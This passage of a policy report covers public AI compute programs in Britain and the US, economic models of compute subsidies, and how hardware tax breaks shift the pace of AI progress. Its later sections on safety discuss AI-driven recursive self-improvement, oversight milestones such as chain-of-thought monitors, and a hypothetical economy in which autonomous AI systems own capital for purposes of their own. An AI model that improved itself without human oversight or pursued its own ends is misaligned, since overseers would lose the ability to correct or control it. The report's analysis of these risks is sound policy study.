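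Two of UKRI's criteria favor different applicants. Applicants can score points by showing that their project would be impossible without AIRR, which is a direct attempt to raise the but-for share. They also have to show that they have used GPUs before and can't make progress without more of them. This keeps beginners from wasting computing time, but it favors people who already had access to GPUs elsewhere.

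Neither academics nor companies pay for computing time, but subsidy rules limit how much of a company's project costs the free time can cover. The limit ranges from 35% for a medium-sized company developing a product to 70% for a small company doing earlier-stage research. If a small company gets £45,000 worth of computing to develop a product, it has to spend at least £55,000 of its own money on staff and other costs. The government can pause any project when it needs the machine for something more urgent.

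### Queues and idle machines

Demand for free computing is high. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that British start-ups submitted more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even with every chip running nonstop for these start-ups alone. The government responded by doubling the computing time available to start-ups. The 67 million GPU-hours probably overstate what the companies would buy with their own money, because applicants lose almost nothing by asking for more.

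Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. Its director said in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* that demand had been "pent up".

A computing program that reports only its number of GPUs can look more generous than it is, because researchers may mostly want the newer ones. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) describes Bede, a system that several universities in the north of England share. Demand for its newer Grace Hopper chips exceeds supply, while its V100s, a model that Nvidia launched in 2017, have spare capacity.

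Even a fully booked machine may be doing little computing. Zachariadis and colleagues distinguish occupancy, the share of a machine that users have reserved, from utilization, the share that is actually computing. Users tend to reserve more time than they need, because the system stops any job that overruns. Most facilities deduct the reserved time from a user's allowance, so nobody can tell from their records how much of the reserved hardware sat idle. The researchers asked British operators for detailed job logs, but none could release them on workable terms in time, so they used public records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in the US. In the months they replayed, jobs took up about a quarter of Anvil's capacity. Anvil consists mostly of ordinary processors, so the figure is weak evidence about GPUs.

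Better scheduling can shorten waits when a machine is busy. In a simulation of heavy demand, Zachariadis and colleagues found that jobs waited an average of 113 minutes when run in order of arrival, and 83 minutes with well-tuned priority rules. Improving the scheduling is cheaper than buying more chips, though the simulation used artificial workloads.

In the United States, most computing time on shared national computers goes to the best-funded universities. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the category with the most research activity, made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the time. These universities also employ many of the people who need large computers, so the figures don't prove that the selection process is unfair. But applying takes staff time and expertise that smaller universities often lack, even when the computing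 is free.

It is too early to say what AIRR has achieved. The government published its first evaluation of AIRR, by the consultancy London Economics, in late 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes the evaluation as covering the facilities' setup and first phase of operation. An earlier London Economics study of other British research computers estimated benefits of £6.50–19.50 for every £1 spent. Zachariadis and colleagues caution that such studies are scarce and use inconsistent methods.

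### How much goes to safety research

Neither NAIRR nor AIRR appears to publish the share of computing time that goes to AI safety research. Such research was among the topics of NAIRR's first 35 projects, announced in the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), and the University of Bristol mentions it among the uses of Isambard-AI.

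The programs' priorities suggest that safety research gets a small share of the compute. Britain's 2026 open access call has six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. A safety project could apply under the first, but applicants would have to present it as a contribution to science. NAIRR does list interpretability, security and trust among its goals. NSF gives dollar values for some of the contributions that partners promised to the pilot, totaling about $57 million, but only one of these is reserved for safety and related work. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society.

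Safety researchers don't always need much computing power. Ten thousand GPU-hours can be enough to study a small open model, though not to repeat a leading lab's training run. So safety researchers' share of the programs' GPU-hours could understate how much the programs help them.

### When subsidizing compute is worth the cost

Economists have begun to model who gains from these subsidies. Qian and colleagues consider one AI provider that sells access to its model to two competing companies, such as makers of legal software. Each company can improve its product by fine-tuning the model (training it further on the company's own data) on the provider's machines. The provider charges one price for fine-tuning and another each time a customer uses the product.

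If a company fine-tunes on V units of data:

- the quality of its product rises by V
- the provider spends c_F × V² on computing
- the company spends c_V × V² on preparing the data.

Doubling the data quadruples the cost because V is squared. The provider sets its prices first. The companies then choose how much data to use, and then set their own prices. Their customers buy more when quality is higher or the price is lower.

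Suppose the government pays part of the provider's computing bill for fine-tuning. Extra fine-tuning then costs the provider less, so the provider lowers the price. The companies use more data and their products get better. Qian and colleagues prove that this subsidy always increases consumer surplus, the value customers get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

The subsidy's benefits exceed what the government spends only if c_F + 2c_V is below a certain threshold, so both computing and data preparation have to be fairly cheap. If preparing data is expensive, cheaper computing doesn't lead a company to use much more data, and most of the subsidy pays for fine-tuning that would have happened anyway. If computing is expensive, the provider's price stays high even with the subsidy, and the result is similar.

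The formulas are simplest when the two companies serve separate customers, and the threshold is then exactly 1. The table shows how much consumer surplus each dollar of subsidy adds in a low-cost case (c_F = 0.2 and c_V = 0.3, for a total of 0.8) and a high-cost case (c_F = 0.8 and c_V = 0.6, for a total of 2).

| Share of computing cost the government pays | Gain per $1, cheap case | Gain per $1, expensive case |
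|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.18 | $0.59 |
| 50% | $1.03 | $0.51 |
| 100% | $0.72 | $0.36 |

Even in the cheap case, free computing fails the test because companies fine-tune far beyond the point where customers value the improvement. This matches the paper's general result that a worthwhile subsidy stops being worthwhile above a certain rate.

The test is strict because it counts only the gains to consumers. The provider and the two companies can also earn more, so a government that cared about their profits would approve some subsidies that fail this test. The model also assumes that the provider can always get more computing power, which isn't true in a shortage. Nobody has measured c_F and c_V for a real market, so the result can't show whether Beijing's program is worth its cost. But in this model a subsidy can become worthwhile as computing gets cheaper, which casts doubt on the common intuition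 that governments should subsidize computing most when it is most expensive.

### When the developer raises its fee

A subsidy can also go to the user. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) studies a company that builds an app on a developer's AI model and pays a fee for each use. The government refunds a fixed amount of every fee. The developer knows this and can change what it charges.

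The model has two periods. In the first, the developer chooses a high or a low fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much it publishes to help others adapt its model. In the second, a rival arrives with a low fee. The more the app company has used the first developer's model, the cheaper it is to keep adapting it, and this experience doesn't carry over to the rival's model. What the developer publishes does carry over, so openness makes it easier to switch. Xu and colleagues find that the developer will choose one of three strategies:

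- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, be fully open, and lose the customer when the rival arrives.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee but publish less, so that switching isn't worthwhile.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily, gains experience and stays.

The subsidy leads the app company to use the model more under any of these strategies. Extra use earns the developer more when the fee is high, so a developer that was nearly indifferent between Dominate and Defend will now choose Defend, which has the higher fee. In the paper's numerical illustration, the developer charges 0.8 per use without the subsidy. With a subsidy of 0.5 per use, it charges 2.5 and the app company pays 2.0. The app company's use of the model in the first period falls by about 40%, and everyone except the developer is worse off.

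The subsidy can also move a developer from Defend to Harvest. The two developers, the app company and its customers then all gain, although Xu and colleagues don't claim that the gains exceed the public cost.

The harmful outcome looks uncommon. In the model, with the same numbers, it occurs only when the strength of the experience effect is between about 0.180 and 0.187, and the possible range is zero to about 0.255. For most other values, the developer keeps its fee unchanged and the app company gets the whole subsidy. The result is all-or-nothing because the model allows only two fees. A real developer can raise its price by a few percent, so it would more likely capture part of the subsidy, as a dominant chip designer can.

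Xu and colleagues note that their result concerns per-use subsidies and may not apply to grants of computing time. A government that gives researchers time on its own supercomputer doesn't have to worry about the fee, because it sets the fee itself. The result is most relevant to vouchers that a company can spend on one developer's model. If users can choose among several cloud providers with spare capacity, a provider that raised its price would lose them.

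### A counterweight to large companies

Supporters of public computing want research that doesn't depend on the largest AI companies. Allen and Taufer note that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. Academics can still study the companies' models, though they often do so with the companies' help. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten current programs that give academics access to AI models or computing, and OpenAI or Anthropic runs six of them. A researcher who publishes an unwelcome finding about a company's model may worry about asking the same company for more credits. Public computing removes that worry, and it can support work that has no commercial value.

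One objection is that the public money goes back to the same chip and cloud companies. The £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, and vouchers go straight to cloud providers. The companies that contribute to NAIRR donate their own products, and Nvidia and Microsoft account for $50 million of the $57 million in contributions with a stated value. A student who learns on donated Azure credits may well become a paying Azure customer.

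How much it matters that public computing centers use Nvidia chips depends on the goal. Research on those chips can still be independent, as long as someone other than Nvidia decides which projects get computing time. Owning a machine protects that independence better than cloud credits do, because the supplier can't withdraw the machine or change its terms. But buying another Nvidia supercomputer doesn't increase competition among suppliers, and in a shortage it takes chips that another buyer would have used.

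Britain is trying to use its next public computer to serve both researchers and industrial policy. *Expression of Interest* (2026), from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), sets out a budget of £750 million. Of this, £150 million is a commitment to buy new kinds of chips for running AI models, and £250 million is for other specialized hardware. The remaining £350 million covers the data center and equipment from established suppliers. The government hopes to open the first part in early 2028. Researchers carry some of the risk of the industrial policy, because the new chips may perform badly or arrive late.

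Canada's fund favors domestic suppliers in a simpler way, by paying a larger share of their customers' bills. A company with a C$300,000 bill pays C$100,000 if its provider is Canadian and C$150,000 if its provider is foreign. A Canadian provider can therefore charge up to 50% more than a foreign one without costing the customer more. The Canadian provider may still use Nvidia chips.

At their present size, public centers can't compete with the leading labs at training the largest models. They are better suited to testing models, studying how they work and adapting those that anyone can download. Even this work requires a steady budget, because chips age quickly. When Bede's funding ended in July 2026, six of the eight universities behind it agreed to pay for another year, and the system stopped reserving time for outside users.

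## What cheaper hardware does to the pace of AI progress and to safety

Public computing centers are too small to change how fast the leading AI models improve. Tax breaks for servers might, because they cover the hardware that trains those models. Existing US tax breaks probably bring progress forward by between two days and a month. The 35% credit that OpenAI wanted for data centers could bring it forward by several months. People who want more time to make AI safe therefore have good reason to worry about the credit, and much less reason to worry about the existing tax breaks.

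### From a tax break to a better model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of how investment in AI leads to automation and growth. In the model, companies' spending on chips, factories, data centers and research increases their effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A training method that gets the same result from half the calculations doubles effective compute, just as buying twice as many chips would. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra income is reinvested in AI.

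The model also includes adjustment costs, so hardware costs more per unit when companies try to build it up quickly. Epoch AI says that economists could readily extend *GATE* to taxes and subsidies. The 2025 version has a single planner who invests on everyone's behalf, so it can't show what happens when companies with different tax bills compete for the same chips.

Of the steps linking tax breaks to AI progress, the effect on hardware is the weakest. The write-off and the state sales tax exemptions together probably account for 1–8% of US spending on AI servers, and the extra machines take time to add up. The past year's chips make up about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold, so a 2% rise in sales makes the total only about 1.2% larger after a year.

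Most of those chips don't go to the leading AI developers either. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue for long, and that once their share is large, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. A subsidy that increases chip production will then matter more to them.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Each year's training spending has been about 3.5 times the previous year's, and since 2023 a dollar has bought 49% more chip performance each year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training runs, but expects these to reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, developers will need even more chips to keep up the same pace.

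The write-off makes a server about 3.2% cheaper to own. At the recent improvement rate of 49% a year, chips with the same performance get that much cheaper in about a month. The 35% credit would be equivalent to about 13 months of improvement.

### How much progress comes from compute

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

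Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They don't discuss subsidies, but their model can also show what happens if compute grows more. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the time horizon.
- C is the compute used for training.
- A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute.
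- E is the compute used for experiments.
- β is larger if new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.
- λ is larger if extra experiments help more.

According to the second equation, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need hardware. After a while, algorithms improve at λ/β times the rate at which experimental compute grows. For OpenAI, an earlier estimate puts λ/β at about 0.95. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. If training and experimental compute grow together, this gives:

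growth of time horizon ≈ 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues count research staff separately and let staff numbers keep growing, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

The same figures imply that the 2% more compute from the write-off would eventually lengthen the time horizon by about 1.8%. A model that could handle an eight-hour task would instead handle one of eight hours and eight minutes. If the 35% credit increased hardware by 30–54%, the model would instead handle a task of 10–12 hours.

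To test the first equation, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them should come mainly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. They don't treat this evidence as decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

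Their forecast depends on the growth rate of compute, which a permanent tax break hardly changes. A tax break raises the amount of hardware slightly, once, and growth then continues at roughly the old rate. A slowdown in growth has a much larger effect because it accumulates. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they estimate that AI will reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and that 80% reliability will be delayed by seven years.

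Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a lot. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly twofold to 37-fold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains directly by training small models on each year's public data with each year's public methods. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This leaves out anything the leading labs kept secret and everything after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

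Patel and Han think research on model design mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, since big training runs tend to break down in ways that small ones don't. On this view, hardware and algorithms depend on each other, and a company that has only one gets much less out of it.

### How many days a subsidy saves

If compute grows g-fold a year, a company with a fraction h more hardware reaches any given level of compute ln(1 + h)/ln(g) years sooner. With fourfold growth, 2% more hardware means getting there about five days sooner (0.0198/1.386 of a year).

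The table applies the formula to several subsidies. The 30% and 54% figures are correct if a 35% credit cuts the cost of owning a server by 35%, the elasticity of companies' demand is 0.6 or 1 respectively, and sellers don't raise their prices.

| Extra hardware | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Fourfold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (existing tax breaks, severe shortage) | 4.0 days | 2.6 days | 2.3 days |
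| 2% (write-off alone) | 7.9 days | 5.2 days | 4.5 days |
| 8% (existing tax breaks, plentiful supply) | 31 days | 20 days | 17 days |
| 30% (35% credit, elasticity 0.6) | 3.4 months | 2.3 months | 2.0 months |
| 54% (35% credit, elasticity 1) | 5.7 months | 3.7 months | 3.2 months |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. For now, the leading developers' compute is growing at closer to the fivefold rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar also buys more performance each year. If chip production starts to hold these developers back, their growth will slow toward 2.5-fold a year. A subsidy would then save more days, because growing compute by 2% takes longer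 when growth is slow.

Most of these figures are upper estimates because the formula attributes all progress to compute, including progress from better algorithms. That is correct if algorithms improve in step with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. But if algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of hardware, and training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year. In that case, 2% more hardware saves only 2.5 days, and the credit saves between one and two months.

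Shortages reduce the effect of the credit much more. In a shortage as severe as the one described earlier, a 35% credit would increase the amount of hardware by only about 7%, assuming companies stayed just as responsive to price changes at higher prices. At fivefold growth, that would save about two weeks instead of two or three months. The rest of the money would go to suppliers.

Developers also need data centers to run the chips in and data to train models on. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Patel and Han ask whether developers will run out of text to train on, which depends on how well AI-written text can replace human writing. They have no particular reason to expect a shortage, but more GPUs would be less useful if there were one.

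AI that helps with research could counteract a slowdown from limited compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, but they also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once its time horizon reached tens of hours.

Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves this out because it assumes that only experiments improve algorithms. Their version with research staff gives an idea of what might change if AI did the researchers' work. A company could then use extra servers to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, and better algorithms would let it run still more researchers on the same machines. With the same figures, 2% more compute would eventually raise effective compute by about 7%, compared with 4% in the main model. The extra hardware would still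 save about the same number of days, since progress would also be faster, but each day would contain more progress.

The feedback could also be stronger than that. If better algorithms kept making research faster without any new hardware, the formula would no longer hold, and a head start of a few days could become a large gap in capability. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this scenario, called a software-only singularity, doesn't happen.

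### How fast AI is improving in 2026

METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace (as summarized in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

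The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

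If METR is right, tax breaks for hardware didn't cause the acceleration, at least not by making training runs larger. But AI systems that do research need servers, so hardware could still limit the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as before and AI, rather than more compute, is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors only that it might meet the threshold soon. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

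Evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

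In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it had not been able to put into pretraining before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), similarly sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this is the reason.

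If gw is right, hardware wasn't the main thing holding back OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and 2025. A subsidy that gave the company 2% more GPUs in those years would have done little for its pretraining until the research was ready.

Broader measures don't show the same jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI found an acceleration around that time in three of the four measures it examined. According to Techkoll, neither this index nor METR's own index shows a further break in the trend in 2026.

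Part of the reason is that loss doesn't capture gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems. This can make the model far more capable without changing how well the underlying model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less pronounced than at OpenAI.

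In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term means that AI helps to design, train and improve its successors.

METR's work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion as Kavukcuoglu's remark. Tax breaks for hardware probably account for a smaller share of the pace of AI progress now than when most of the gains came from larger training runs.

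### Less time to make AI safe

Cheaper hardware lets developers reach any given capability sooner, which leaves less time for alignment research (making AI do what its developers intend) and for building oversight. Several people at the leading labs now want more time for this work, but their proposals concern the pace of development, not tax breaks, so the link to subsidies is an inference.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, measured partly by pretraining loss, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. He expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models improve. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing and writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

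Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for slower progress at the frontier. According to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, he worries that people's ability to understand and supervise these systems may not keep up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that recursive self-improvement will probably kill everyone if it comes this quickly, though he also lists reasons why it might not happen.

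The most direct reply is that existing tax breaks barely change the time available. Ending the write-off would give safety researchers about one more week. By comparison, if AI progress doubles in speed, developers do a year's work in six months. A limit like Pachocki's would slow progress far more than ending the write-off, if developers kept to it. The reply doesn't hold for a 35% credit on servers, which could take months away from safety researchers, at very large public expense.

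If every developer has to stop at a common limit until monitoring improves, cheaper hardware gets them to the limit sooner but not past it. Once they reach it, the subsidy no longer reduces the time available to improve oversight, though developers with billions of dollars of new servers might press harder for monitoring to be declared good enough.

Limits based on loss also have weaknesses. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so the companies' scores aren't comparable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download and found that capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the same holds at the leading labs, a cap on loss could at most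 halve the speed of progress. Developers would put more of their hardware into reinforcement learning and into letting models work longer on each problem, so subsidized servers would still speed up their progress.

Critics suspect that the labs have another motive for calling for a slowdown. cnBeta describes their worry that strict rules would protect large companies, which can afford to comply, from smaller rivals and open-source projects. This objection applies to some ways of slowing AI down, but it doesn't show that more time would be useless. It is also a weak objection to repealing a tax break, since the largest companies receive most of the money.

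### A longer lead for the more careful

Some people would accept faster progress if it kept the right country or company ahead. Lehane used a comparison with China when he asked the White House for subsidies on OpenAI's behalf, and the Tax Foundation's Lautz and colleagues warn that taxing data centers would send AI investment abroad. Their arguments are mainly about investment and industrial strength. They become safety arguments only if American developers would use a lead to take precautions and would be more careful than the foreign developers who might overtake them.

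The American lead over China in computing power is already large compared with what a tax break adds. The United States has received about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China about 10%. At 2.5-fold growth a year, China would need a little over two years to grow from its share to the American one. The write-off adds about eight days to that. The comparison is crude because Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad and a lead in hardware isn't the same as a lead in models. But it fits the view of Wyden's staff that ending the tax breaks would not threaten the United States' position.

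General tax breaks do even less for a careful lab that wants to stay ahead of a careless one in the same country. If both get 2% more hardware, both reach the next level of capability about five days earlier, and the gap between them stays the same. But a profitable company gets the write-off sooner than a loss-making one, so the tax break can widen the more profitable lab's lead, whether or not that lab is careful.

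### Safety work, pauses and inspection

More hardware could also help safety researchers. One example Pachocki gives of his milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would need computing power to build and test such monitors and to run them alongside their models. Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan uses this to argue for subsidies.

An untargeted subsidy is a poor way to provide compute for safety work. If safety teams keep the same share of a lab's computing power, 2% more hardware gives 2% more to both them and the teams that make models more capable. A lab that spends $50 million a year on compute for monitoring would save at most $1.6 million through the write-off. Governments can do better by giving safety researchers time on public machines, as long as they actually reserve time for this.

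Another concern is that chips would keep accumulating if governments or labs agreed to pause training. Suppose developers stop training larger models for a year, but factories keep shipping chips and the total grows 2.5-fold. When the pause ends, developers could train on 2.5 times as much hardware as before and skip the steps in between. If a new tax credit had also raised the total by 30%, they would have 3.25 times as much. Safety researchers would then have less chance to learn from each generation of models before the next.

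OpenAI's recent history may be a small example of AI progress catching up after a delay, if gw's account is correct. For about two years, the company couldn't use its growing computing power for larger pretraining runs, and when it could, the loss fell quickly. Nobody intended the delay as a pause, and research continued throughout, so the example shows only that such catching up is possible.

During a pause, owners could use the same chips to serve customers with existing models and give more computing time to safety research. The stockpile also matters less as it ages, because a dollar buys 49% more performance each year. Whether subsidized hardware makes a pause more dangerous therefore depends on what owners may do with their servers during the pause and whether it also covers new chip purchases.

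The location of the hardware also matters, because a government can send inspectors into a data center on its own territory but has to negotiate for access to one abroad. When chips are scarce, a US tax break mostly moves them from foreign buyers to American ones, which hardly speeds up overall progress but puts more of the chips under American law. Someone who trusts US oversight could see that as a gain for safety, while someone in another country might see it as a loss of control.

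Outsiders can already estimate a site's computing power from satellite images, as Cottier and Bye did in Inner Mongolia, but the images can't show what the owner is training or whether anyone is monitoring the result. Senator Warner's bill would require large US data centers to report their electricity and water use, which would also help officials locate big clusters but wouldn't give them any information about the models inside. According to cnBeta, Anthropic is willing to give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, so that they can follow how it trains models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Inspectors would need that kind of access wherever the servers were, and a tax break by itself doesn't provide it.

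## Whether AI hardware should be subsidized, taxed or treated like other capital

Today's US tax breaks bring AI progress forward by a month at most, so the case for or against them depends mostly on their effects on economic growth, public revenue, workers and people living near data centers. Many economists start from neutrality, the idea that the tax system should treat a server like any other machine. Anyone who wants a subsidy or a special tax then has to explain why servers are different.

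### Normal returns and rents

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, defend neutrality by dividing profit into a normal return and economic rent. The normal return is the smallest return that would persuade investors to fund a project, given its risk. Economic rent is any profit above that.

Suppose investors require an 8% return, and two companies each spend $100 million on servers that last one year. One company has an ordinary site, while the other has the only site in the region with spare electricity and can therefore charge more.

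| | Ordinary site | Site with scarce power |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | $8 million | $30 million |
| Normal return | $8 million | $8 million |
| Rent | 0 | $22 million |
| Profit left after a 25% tax on all profit | $6 million | $22.5 million |
| Profit left after a 50% tax on rent only | $8 million | $19 million |

The tax on all profit cuts the first company's return to 6%. Its investors can get 8% elsewhere, so it doesn't build, and the government collects only $7.5 million, all from the second company. With the tax on rent, both companies build and the government collects $11 million.

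Korinek and Lockwood would therefore avoid taxing the normal return on productive capital and tax rents heavily where governments can identify them. Land is the textbook target, because taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. The largest rents from AI hardware may go to its producers rather than its buyers. If chip producers make monopoly profits, a tax on those profits would be efficient. But Korinek and Lockwood warn against confusing temporary scarcity with permanent scarcity. A heavy tax on memory makers' profits during a shortage could discourage them from building the factories that would end it.

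A government can tax rent without measuring it. Because of the write-off, the corporate tax on servers bought with shareholders' money already falls only on rent. To get the same result for servers bought with debt, Congress would have to end the interest deduction for them, which would raise taxes on companies that borrow to build.

Rent is also hard to tell apart from a reward for risk. Suppose ten start-ups each invest $100 million. Nine fail and the tenth takes in $1.08 billion. Its profit of $980 million looks like almost pure rent, yet investors in the ten start-ups together made only 8%. If the government takes half of the winner's profit and gives the losers nothing, investors as a group get back $590 million of their $1 billion, and fewer will finance the next ten. To avoid this, the government would have to share losses as fully as it shares gains, which few tax systems do.

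The Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute make similar arguments that companies building data centers should be able to recover their costs and then pay tax on their profits. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* adds that AI could affect the economy in many ways, so Congress should choose reforms that make sense in any of those cases. This is a good argument for caution, but it is less reassuring about revenue because it relies on existing taxes to reach the profits. Shareholders can postpone tax on their gains for decades, and US law cancels the tax on gains they still hold at death.

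### Compute taxes, and an exception for autonomous AI

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht explains that people use "compute tax" for two proposals, a tax on owning GPUs and data centers and a tax on using them. Some versions of the usage tax charge for each token, the small piece of text or other data that a model processes.

Korinek and Lockwood advise against the tax on ownership for now because it discourages investment, just as the 25% tax in the example above does. They rely on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that, under certain conditions, a government that can tax consumption should not distort how businesses produce things. If a tax on servers makes a drug company use a slower and more expensive method, the economy gets the same drug at a higher cost. The Cato Institute (2026) makes the same point, calling servers intermediate goods and arguing that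 taxes on them raise costs before anyone has made a final product.

Korinek and Lockwood find a tax on consumers' use of AI more acceptable because it works like a sales tax. They would exempt business users, as a value-added tax does in effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, have both proposed token taxes. Steyer wants large AI companies to pay a fraction of a cent per unit of data into a public investment fund. In Congress, Leddy reports, Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would link the rate of a token tax to the unemployment rate and spend the revenue on jobs programs.

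Opponents of a tax also worry about who would pay it. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that higher costs would discourage companies, especially small ones, from adopting AI. It cites the Congressional Budget Office's projection that US productivity will grow by only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, and presents AI as a way to raise that rate. This is a reason not to tax AI without a purpose, but a subsidy would have to benefit people other than the buyer, because companies already have a motive to buy tools that make them more productive.

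Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes for a later economy in which autonomous AI systems own most capital and use a growing share of output for purposes of their own. Taxes on wages and on human consumption would then miss most of the economy. In their model, the government takes a share τ of the AI's capital each year for people to consume, and the rest keeps growing. β measures patience: people value a given level of well-being next year at β times its value today. With a standard assumption about how much people gain from extra consumption, their lifetime well-being is:

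ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)² + a constant

The first term rises with the tax because people consume more now, while the second falls because less capital is left to grow. The total is highest when τ = 1 − β. If β is 0.96, the best tax is 4% of the capital each year, which would take about half of an 8% return. The best tax rises to about 11% if AI capital earns 20% a year and people are less willing to postpone consumption.

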